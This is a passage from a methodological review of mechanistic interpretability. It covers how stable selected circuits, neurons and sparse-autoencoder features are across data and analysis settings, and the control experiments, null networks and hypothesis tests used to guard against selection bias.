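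The reference can also miss effects that require three or more regions together, or that depend on tokens other than the last one in a region. SAE features aren't perpendicular, so the parts need not sum to the whole, but one can still compare the features' effect with that of the whole state.

The check assumes that a perfect patch would make the model answer as it does on the source input. *MIB*'s multiple-choice task and *RAVEL* have a different goal, and a good direction should score higher on them than whole-state patching because it leaves the other variables unchanged. On these tasks, a ratio above 1 doesn't indicate inflation, but the comparison can't rule it out either.

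## Repeated analyses with changed data and settings

Even without training anything, an analyst makes many choices, such as which prompts to use, how to score units and what to replace ablated values with. Another analyst could reasonably choose differently and might then select different units or reach a different conclusion. Several studies have tested this by repeating an analysis on the same model with different choices. Most of these analyses were used to select edges, the connections between components, so the results may not apply to neurons.

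### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two sets A and B is the Jaccard overlap:

J(A,B) = (number of units in both sets) / (number of units in at least one of them)

The Jaccard index J is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two analysts each pick 12 neurons and 6 of them are the same, they have picked 18 different neurons in total, so J = 6/18 ≈ 0.33, even though they agree on half of each list.

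The overlap also falls when the sets differ in size. A set of 10 units that lies entirely inside a set of 100 has an overlap of only 0.1 with it. A low value can therefore mean that two analysts picked different units, or only that one kept more.

### The same method on new data

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tested integrated gradients on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and completing "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. The researchers changed the data in three ways and selected edges again each time.

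| Change | Average overlap | Circuit's answer differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same examples with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generate new examples | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling changed the circuits more than new examples did, which is odd because resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data. The resampled examples came from an existing dataset and the new ones from a generator, so a difference in size or variety may explain the result. The paraphrasing test also left out the agreement task.

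The researchers then kept the data fixed and tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama. On IOI, the overlap with the most typical of the seven circuits ranged from 0.07 to 1. This instability isn't surprising, because the circuits were poor. They had only 3 to 12 edges, and each gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of the examples.

The results for the task with years are more worrying. Six of the seven circuits differed from the model on only about 20% of the examples, yet some had few edges in common. One had 10 edges and shared three of them with the most typical circuit, which had 28. An analyst who looked only at the error rates would have had no reason to prefer one circuit over the other.

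### Thousands of analyses of one task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using software that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders released with a 2024 paper. That paper showed that seemingly minor choices about ablation can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score.

Mahale varied the objective for scoring edges, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed used to pick the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before running the main analysis. The plan had 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed, which left 15,840. No circuit met the size threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

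A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how many components take part. Mahale asked whether a company could rely on such claims in the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems.

The claims often contradicted each other. Of the 7,561 circuits, 47.9% pointed to early layers, 43.6% to late layers and 8.5% to middle layers. Two analyses picked at random gave different claims 73% of the time, or 57% if only the layers were compared. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered the 73% to 59%, while fixing any other single setting left it at 70% or more. The choice of prompts hardly mattered here, since fixing the seed lowered the disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points.

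The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, but much of this low overlap comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Mahale's counts for each size imply that in 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. Those pairs could not have had an overlap above 4% even if the smaller circuit had been entirely inside the larger one.

Mahale shows that size also inflates the disagreement between claims. Among circuits with the same number of edges, two analyses disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random sets of edges of equal size, so the selected circuits carry some information. However, the 27% average includes circuits with 5,000 edges or more, which all led to the same claim. Among circuits with up to 2,000 edges, which a person might hope to understand, two of the same size disagreed about 45% of the time.

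The split between early and late layers also depends on the mix of analyses. The size rule rejected 78% of the analyses that used the sufficiency metric but almost none of those that used the comprehensiveness metric, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%. The study also covers only one model and one task. It is good evidence that a claim about layers can depend on the settings, but its percentages are unlikely to hold elsewhere.

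### Can different circuits carry out the same computation?

Two analysts' searches may keep different edges and still find the same mechanism, because different edges may serve the same function. Yavuz similarly found disjoint groups of neurons that could each flip an answer.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. For each, they selected a circuit three times with ACDC, using new sequences every time. ACDC goes through the edges and removes each one whose patching barely changes the output.

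In the largest model, circuits from different conditions had an average overlap of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for circuits from the same condition. Repeating the search changed the edges almost as much as changing the words did, so the low overlap between conditions is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

They then tested what the differing edges do:

- The edges that all five conditions shared recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model.
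- Adding the edges found in just one condition raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. These edges clearly aren't specialised for one kind of word.
- Edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the shared edges and the full circuits, in every model except the smallest.

Keeping only the edges that appear in every run may therefore throw away most of a working circuit. Keeping those that appear in most runs works much better.

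A method that could not detect specialisation would give the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A word at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this clearly separated.

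Another of their tests is weaker evidence. They copied the whole state at the last position from a prompt with rare words into one with common words, or the reverse. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the source at least 94% of the time. But this figure is for the layer where patching worked best, usually near the end of the network. By then the state may already contain the answer, so copying it doesn't show that earlier layers computed the answer in the same way.

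A smaller version of the analysis, on subject-verb agreement, gave similar results. The circuits differed between runs, but they also worked on nouns with different frequencies from those used to find them. Keeping only the edges found in most conditions preserved nearly all of the accuracy.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale rejects the idea that the IOI circuits are interchangeable. The argument rests on Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two circuits are right or wrong on the same examples, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

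κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 95% of examples and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, and kappa is 0. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of examples, with a kappa of 0.015.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar. In the models above 70 million parameters, their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but kappa was near zero for repeated searches in the same condition and 0.15 to 0.27 across conditions. They still call the circuits functionally interchangeable, because circuits did as well on test examples from other searches as on their own. The two studies' measurements are compatible, but Mahale applies a stricter standard, requiring circuits to make the same mistakes as well as be equally accurate.

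Kappa is a harsh test for circuits that are nearly always right, because it then depends on a few mistakes that may come from whatever the search happened to remove. It is also uninformative for circuits that can't do the task. Mahale's circuits have accuracies starting at 51%, about what guessing between the two names would give, and a third of them had only 10 edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead chose their search thresholds so that the circuits kept most of the model's accuracy.

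Mahale's larger circuits reached 95% accuracy, but kappa stayed below 0.05, so poor circuits don't fully explain the low agreement. The random seeds may also contribute. If Mahale scored circuits with different seeds on different prompts, the circuits' mistakes would look unrelated regardless of what the circuits computed.

Equal accuracy is also weak evidence for a single mechanism, since two different mechanisms can be equally accurate. The results on frequency are more convincing because edges from one condition helped on all the others. But Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model contains several independent pathways or the search finds different parts of one pathway.

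### Averaging over prompts or selecting for each prompt

These studies score units over many prompts and select one set for the whole task, which favours units with a steady effect. A unit that changes the output by 1 on only a tenth of the prompts has an average effect of 0.1, so it ranks below a unit that always has an effect of 0.2. If a unit raises the output by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, its effects cancel and its average is zero. Selecting units separately for each prompt would find both the unit that rarely has an effect and the one whose effects cancel.

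Bayat Makou and colleagues describe work by Franco and others (2026), who traced a circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The circuits fell into families that depended on features of the sentence template, such as the order of the names. A name mover head could keep its general role while carrying quite different internal signals in different templates. A set of components that works on average may therefore combine several circuits, and two analysts who use different proportions of the templates could get different sets.

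In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for single prompts across six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit contained every unit selected for at least half of the prompts.

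Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were more consistent across prompts than neuron circuits, but less specific to a task. With integrated gradients, 89% of the heads and blocks in a typical prompt's circuit were also in the task circuit, and with RelP 78% were. For neurons, the figures were about 4% and 5%. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did. For heads and MLP blocks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Mean ablation gave the same pattern as setting units to zero.

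The size and makeup of the coarse circuits explain much of their consistency. Gemma-2-2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 units. With integrated gradients, nearly all of these were MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Almost any two prompts will therefore share most of their units, and removing nearly every MLP block will damage almost any task.

Long lists may partly explain the low consistency of the neuron circuits. Li and Subramani's smallest lists, the top 1%, contained more than 2,000 neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement. Many of the remaining neurons may have effects so small that their rank is mostly noise.

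Li and Subramani also repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, using integrated gradients:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit found in the task circuit | 91–100% | 9% | 17% |
| Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit, as a share of normal accuracy | 0% | 30% | 28% |

Features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where the share rose from 4% to 41%. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 units instead of 2,242, but they left out the SAEs' error terms. The experiment also took its 10% from only the features that differed between the two inputs, which made each prompt's list much shorter than the list of neurons. Features from a dictionary four times as large were no more consistent on the three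 tasks tested.

On the IOI task, removing the 256 features that most prompts shared left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which made the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. An analyst who keeps only units that recur across prompts could therefore get a stable list of units that contribute little to choosing the name.

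Changing the scoring formula also changed the selected set, and by more than changing the task did. For the same task, the heads and MLP blocks chosen by integrated gradients and by RelP had an average overlap of 0.23. When integrated gradients was used for two different tasks, the circuits had an overlap of 0.56.

### Units near the cutoff

Some disagreement is unavoidable whenever a ranking has a cutoff. Suppose 10,000 units have true effects that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.06, and each measured effect has a standard error of 0.02. Two analysts measure every unit on separate data and each keep the top 100. Their lists will share about 54 units, a Jaccard overlap of 0.37, even though the standard error is a third of the standard deviation of the true effects.

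The analysts disagree mostly about units near the cutoff. A unit that barely makes the first analyst's list has about a 30% chance of making the second's, while a unit that scores 1.5 times the cutoff has about a 97% chance. If the spread of true effects were no larger than the noise, the two lists would have about 13 units in common.

The circuits from different word frequencies show this pattern. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by a separate gradient-based score. The edges shared by all frequency conditions were typically well above the cutoff, while 59% to 84% of the edges found in only one condition fell below it.

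SAEs apply their own cutoff before the analyst selects any features. At each token, a TopK SAE scores every feature in its dictionary, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and sets the rest to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, defines a feature's margin as the distance between its score and the point where it would enter or leave this selection. The public SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features, and many of the remaining features score just below the cutoff.

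Li set one feature to zero and checked which features the SAE at the next layer kept. The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases across five pairs of SAEs. When it changed, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in the features' weights. A gradient-based estimate that keeps the original selection misses the features that enter. On one pair of SAEs, its median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Adding the predicted change to every feature's score and then selecting again reduced the error to 12%.

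Better predictions of the weights didn't give better predictions of the model's behaviour. On subject-verb agreement, the estimate that reselected features was worse at predicting how the output would change. Adding and dropping features changed the reconstructed state more than the model's actual state changed. A feature can therefore enter or leave an analyst's list while the model changes much less than the reconstruction does.

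Li also compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. When Li transferred a graph of feature effects from one SAE to another, much of the graph disappeared if each SAE kept only its own selected features. The missing part was on features just below the selection cutoff. Some of the apparent disagreement between SAEs may therefore come from the selection rule, and an analyst can check for this by looking at those features.

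### Reporting how much the choices matter

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends repeating the selection on resampled data, reporting the average overlap and the variation in the circuit's error, justifying the settings, and testing alternatives to them. Resampling alone would have missed most of the disagreement on IOI in GPT-2 small, where settings mattered far more than prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, taking a majority vote over the edges, and testing each circuit on the other conditions before claiming that two circuits are different mechanisms.

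Mahale proposes a stricter procedure for claims that others will rely on. The analyst lists every setting that a competent person could defend, publishes the rule for deriving a claim from a circuit, runs the analysis with every combination of settings, and reports how many of the analyses support the most common claim. Mahale would accept a claim only if at least 80% of the analyses supported it. The most common claim about IOI reached 41%.

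This forces analysts to disclose choices that readers otherwise can't see. But counting analyses gives the same weight to a circuit that performs at chance as to one that reproduces the model's behaviour, and whoever writes the list of settings can shift the result by adding more versions of one option. It would be better to count a claim only if its circuit passes a faithfulness test on held-out pairs. Many of the 10-edge circuits would probably fail this test, and agreement among the rest would be more informative.

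## Control experiments for selection bias

Patching a selected set of units can have a large effect on held-out pairs, yet no larger than patching a random set. For example, patching either of two sets of neurons, one selected and one random, might move the output 30% of the way to the source output. Researchers use four kinds of control, each testing a different explanation for a large effect.

| Control | Question | Result that counts against the set |
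|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts | Was the effect noise? | The effect mostly disappears |
| Random sets of equal size | Would any set do? | Many random sets have as large an effect |
| Sets matched on activation strength | Is it only the size of the disturbance? | Matched sets have as large an effect |
| Untrained networks | Does the method find structure where nothing was learned? | The method scores as well there |

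None of these controls can replace the others. In the earlier example of 10,000 units with no true effect, the top 100 would score far higher than a random 100 on the pairs used for selection, but not on new pairs.

Testing on fresh prompt pairs isn't enough by itself, because an effect that almost any set of neurons would have also shows up on fresh pairs. Comparing the selected set with random sets can also be misleading. Many neurons are nearly inactive on a given prompt, so patching random ones changes very little, and the selected set may have a larger effect only because its neurons are more active.

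### Dead salmon and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and others put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

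The paper collects similar results from interpretability, where methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, can still look plausible after someone randomises the weights.
- Probes can read information accurately from randomised representations.
- Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers.
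- Exhaustive searches of toy models find many incompatible circuits, even in random networks.
- Methods that align a network with an algorithm can succeed on random networks, as Sutter and colleagues showed with non-linear maps.

The proposed remedy is to run the whole method on B "null" networks that lack the mechanism in question, such as copies with new random weights. If T is the score on the real network, then

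p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

Any search for good units has to be repeated on each null network. The main advantage of this test is that the null scores then include the same kind of selection bias as the real score.

The paper tried the test on probes, with 100 random networks in each experiment. Probes on every layer of BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random networks. A random layer still preserves a lot of information about which words a review contains, which is often enough to classify it. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on random layers.

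Another experiment used Pythia-160m to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers on top of them lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random layers was clear. With guessing as the baseline, one would have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

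These experiments didn't involve patching. An untrained network is harder to use as a control for patching because it usually can't do the task, so m(source) − m(base) is close to zero and dividing by it gives meaningless scores. A researcher can compare raw effects instead, or use a milder null. The paper suggests re-randomising one block, shuffling the labels, or applying a random rotation to the state. A rotation keeps all the information but mixes the neurons, so it can test whether the neurons are better units than arbitrary axes.

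The paper argues that false positives are not the only problem, because several explanations may fit equally well. In its version of the OR case, units A and B both copy the input, so the circuits {A} and {B} tie on both faithfulness and size. Comparing {A} with random sets would not have revealed that {B} works too. Setting single units to chosen values rules out both circuits. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the network's output to 1, which {B} fails to predict, and {A} fails the same test on B. Where no experiment can separate the candidates, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

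### Hypothesis tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied five tests to circuits made of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks.

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the test |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the full model on about half of the inputs (40% to 60%) | does not reject it |
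| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores | does not reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing a useless edge would, over 90% of the time | does not reject it for any edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | rejects it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | rejects it |

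The minimality test needs examples of useless edges. Shi and colleagues got them by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new edges, on the assumption that a random path contributes nothing.

The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from small transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. Two more were the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences in a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in Python documentation in a four-layer model. The last two, both in GPT-2 small, were the IOI circuit and the "greater-than" circuit, which completes a year with a later one.

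| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main text counts the circuit as minimal, while an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones. None of the four circuits from trained models was close to equivalence. The IOI circuit scored higher than the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%.

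A circuit passes these three tests when the data don't show a problem, and it is more likely to pass when the dataset is small. The induction dataset had only 40 sequences, for example, so the induction circuit's pass on the independence test is weak evidence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real failures.

The tests for sufficiency and partial necessity compare a circuit with random circuits. For each comparison, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits, adding random paths from input to output until each reached a given size. To pass at the 5% level, a circuit must outperform at least 96 of the 100. All four circuits from trained models were significantly more faithful than random circuits of their own size. The IOI and greater-than circuits also outperformed random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

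That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit can be almost as large as the model and still be easy to outperform. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each one independently with probability 0.9, it includes all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Comparing a circuit with smaller versions of itself is a more demanding test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

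In the test of partial necessity, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed this test when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model. Removing the IOI or greater-than circuit even did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This is possible because Shi and colleagues removed an edge by giving it its value from a corrupted prompt. Replacing every edge this way produces the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only some edges mixes values from two prompts, and the resulting output can be further from the right answer. The pattern disappeared when they set the edges to zero instead.

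### Matched controls for SAE features

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single token and its variants. They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in that token's logit. They compared this with the effect of removing five random features from the same dictionary, at the same positions and on the same token's logit. Each random feature's average activation was within a factor of two of the studied feature's.

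Across seven combinations of model and dictionary, the selected features lowered the logit significantly more than the controls in 178 of 208 layers. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues also divided the features into quartiles by activation strength. Even in the lowest quartile, the selected features lowered the logit more, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.27 to 0.43, where 0 means no difference and 1 means the selected feature lowered the logit more in every comparison. The correlation rose to between 0.69 and 0.83 in the highest quartile. The difference is therefore clearer when activation is stronger, but activation strength doesn't fully explain it.

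The effects were often tiny, however. The median selected feature in Gemma-2-2B lowered its token's logit by 0.002 to 0.005, depending on the dictionary. That is at least 40 times the median for the controls, but far too little to matter for most predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median reduction for selected features was 0.37.

Matching on activation strength leaves another explanation open. Cho and colleagues had selected features whose directions point towards the embedding of one token, and removing such a direction might lower that token's logit whatever the feature does in the model. So they also compared the selected features with controls whose directions were as close as possible to the same embedding. The selected features still lowered the logit significantly more in eight of the nine layers tested. But in layer 1 of Llama, they lowered it by 1.91 on average and the new controls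 by 1.32, so most of the effect in that layer could come from the direction alone. Close matches were also rare. In the Llama layers, the best available controls were typically 0.51 lower in cosine similarity to the embedding, so even this comparison probably favours the selected features.

### Separate data for discovery, validation and testing

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for SAE features behind wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They used eight datasets and two Gemma 3 models, and split the questions into 60% for discovery, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Using only the discovery and validation questions, they selected 55 features that predicted errors, after dropping those that mainly tracked the prompt format, the answer letter or the topic. They then changed one feature at a time on the test questions,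 and did the same with random features that were active on those questions.

| Result on test questions | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in margin, question and options | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected, question and options | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Average change in margin, last token of prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer, and the table gives the absolute change in this margin. The selected features had a modestly larger effect than random ones both in the text of the question and in the text of the options, and the 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero. At the last token, random features had the larger effect.

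The selected features didn't provide a way to correct errors. About 41,000 interventions on the question and options turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. Someone who saw only the higher correction rate might have concluded that the features cause mistakes.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues didn't match the random features on how much they changed the model's state. When they adjusted for this statistically, the difference in margin remained clear only in the options. The advantage in the question text may therefore have come from larger changes to the state. Cho and colleagues designed their matched controls to rule out this possibility.

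### Features chosen because they have labels

Researchers often test the features they can interpret. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, did this with two transformers trained on gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT. Their inputs are lists of genes instead of words. Kendiukhov chose 50 features in each model that biological databases linked to known processes, such as cell division. The experiment set each feature to zero and compared the change in output for the genes in its annotation with the change for all other genes:

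specificity = change for annotated genes / change for other genes

A value of 1 means the patch affected both groups equally. The median was 2.36 in Geneformer, where 30 of the 50 features scored above 2. In scGPT the median was 0.98, and no feature scored above 2. Kendiukhov had not saved the gene activity levels for scGPT and set them all to 1 in this experiment, so this difference doesn't show that the two models work differently.

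The Geneformer result also needs a better baseline than 1. A feature's annotation comes from the 20 genes on which it is most active, so setting the feature to zero will tend to disturb those genes most, whatever the annotation is. One could check this by repeating the measurement on unannotated features, using the genes on which each feature is most active in place of an annotation.

Without such a comparison, the experiment doesn't show whether annotated features are more specific than others or whether they matter most to the model. About half of Geneformer's features have no annotation. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) also left these out, tracing the effects of only the 30 best-annotated features in each layer it studied. In a follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive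 Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov traced all 4,065 features that were active often enough in one layer. Of the 20 that affected the largest number of later features, eight had no annotation.

Kendiukhov presents this as evidence that earlier work was biased towards well-understood biology. But 46% of all the features in that layer were unannotated, so a random sample of 20 would contain about nine. Unannotated features are therefore about as common among the most connected features as in the layer overall. Choosing by annotation misses a large share of the important features, but it doesn't systematically avoid them.

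### A complete design

Suppose a researcher has 600 prompt pairs like "The parents" and "The parent", and wants to know whether 20 neurons in Pythia-1b carry grammatical number from the subject to the verb. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Split the pairs.** Put 400 pairs in a selection set and 200 in a test set, with no noun in both. Decide on the output measure, the size of the set and the direction of the expected effect. Here the measure is ρ, the share of the gap between the base and source outputs that the patch closes.
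2. **Select and freeze S.** On the 400 selection pairs, rank the neurons by attribution score, patch the top 300 one at a time and keep the best 20. Save the list with layers and token positions, and don't change it after this point.
3. **Measure S on the fresh pairs.** Patch all 20 neurons together on the 200 test pairs. Suppose S scores 0.80 on the selection pairs and 0.71 on the test pairs. The second number is the one to report. If the score varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval is about 0.65 to 0.77.
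4. **Draw 1,000 matched sets.** For each neuron in S, find other neurons in the same layer and position that disturb the residual stream about as much. The size of a neuron's disturbance is its average change between base and source, ignoring the sign, times the length of its output vector. Ordinary runs on the test pairs are enough to calculate this. Build each control set by drawing one match for every neuron in S.
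5. **Patch every control set on the same 200 test pairs** and compute the rank-based p-value:

p = (1 + number of control sets that score at least as high as S) / 1,001

If 24 control sets score 0.71 or more, p = 25/1,001, or about 0.025, and if none do, p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The formula adds 1 because S counts as one of the 1,001 sets. If S were another random draw from the matched neurons, it would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would have about a 1 in 1,001 chance of ranking first. For the same reason, a comparison with a single random set can't give a p-value below 0.5, however large the difference.

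Papers should report the control scores along with the p-value. If S scores 0.71 and the best control scores 0.10, S clearly stands out from the controls. If the controls typically score 0.60 and the best scores 0.70, the p-value is the same, but patching almost any neurons with a similar disturbance produces most of the effect.

Step 5 takes about 200,000 patched runs, a seventh of what a greedy search for 12 neurons among 300 would take on the 400 selection pairs. With 99 control sets, step 5 takes a tenth as many runs, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

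Matching is often the hardest step, because there may be few controls as active as the most active neurons. The researcher can then accept looser matches, but should report how much weaker the controls are. Comparing the total disturbance from patching each set also helps, because the neurons' output vectors can reinforce or cancel each other.

The researcher can test the search as well as the set by repeating steps 1 to 3 on placebo pairs, in which the noun changes but its number does not, such as "The parents" and "The keys". The base and source outputs are then nearly equal, so the researcher has to measure the raw change in the output. A large effect on the placebo selection pairs that disappears on the placebo test pairs shows how much the search can produce from noise. An effect that remains on the test pairs must come from something other than grammatical number. This control serves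 much the same purpose as an untrained network, but uses a model that can do the task.

The same design works for attention heads and SAE features, with a suitable measure of disturbance. For a direction trained with DAS, the researcher also has to compare the effect with that of whole-state patching, because testing on fresh pairs doesn't remove the excess effect that training can produce.
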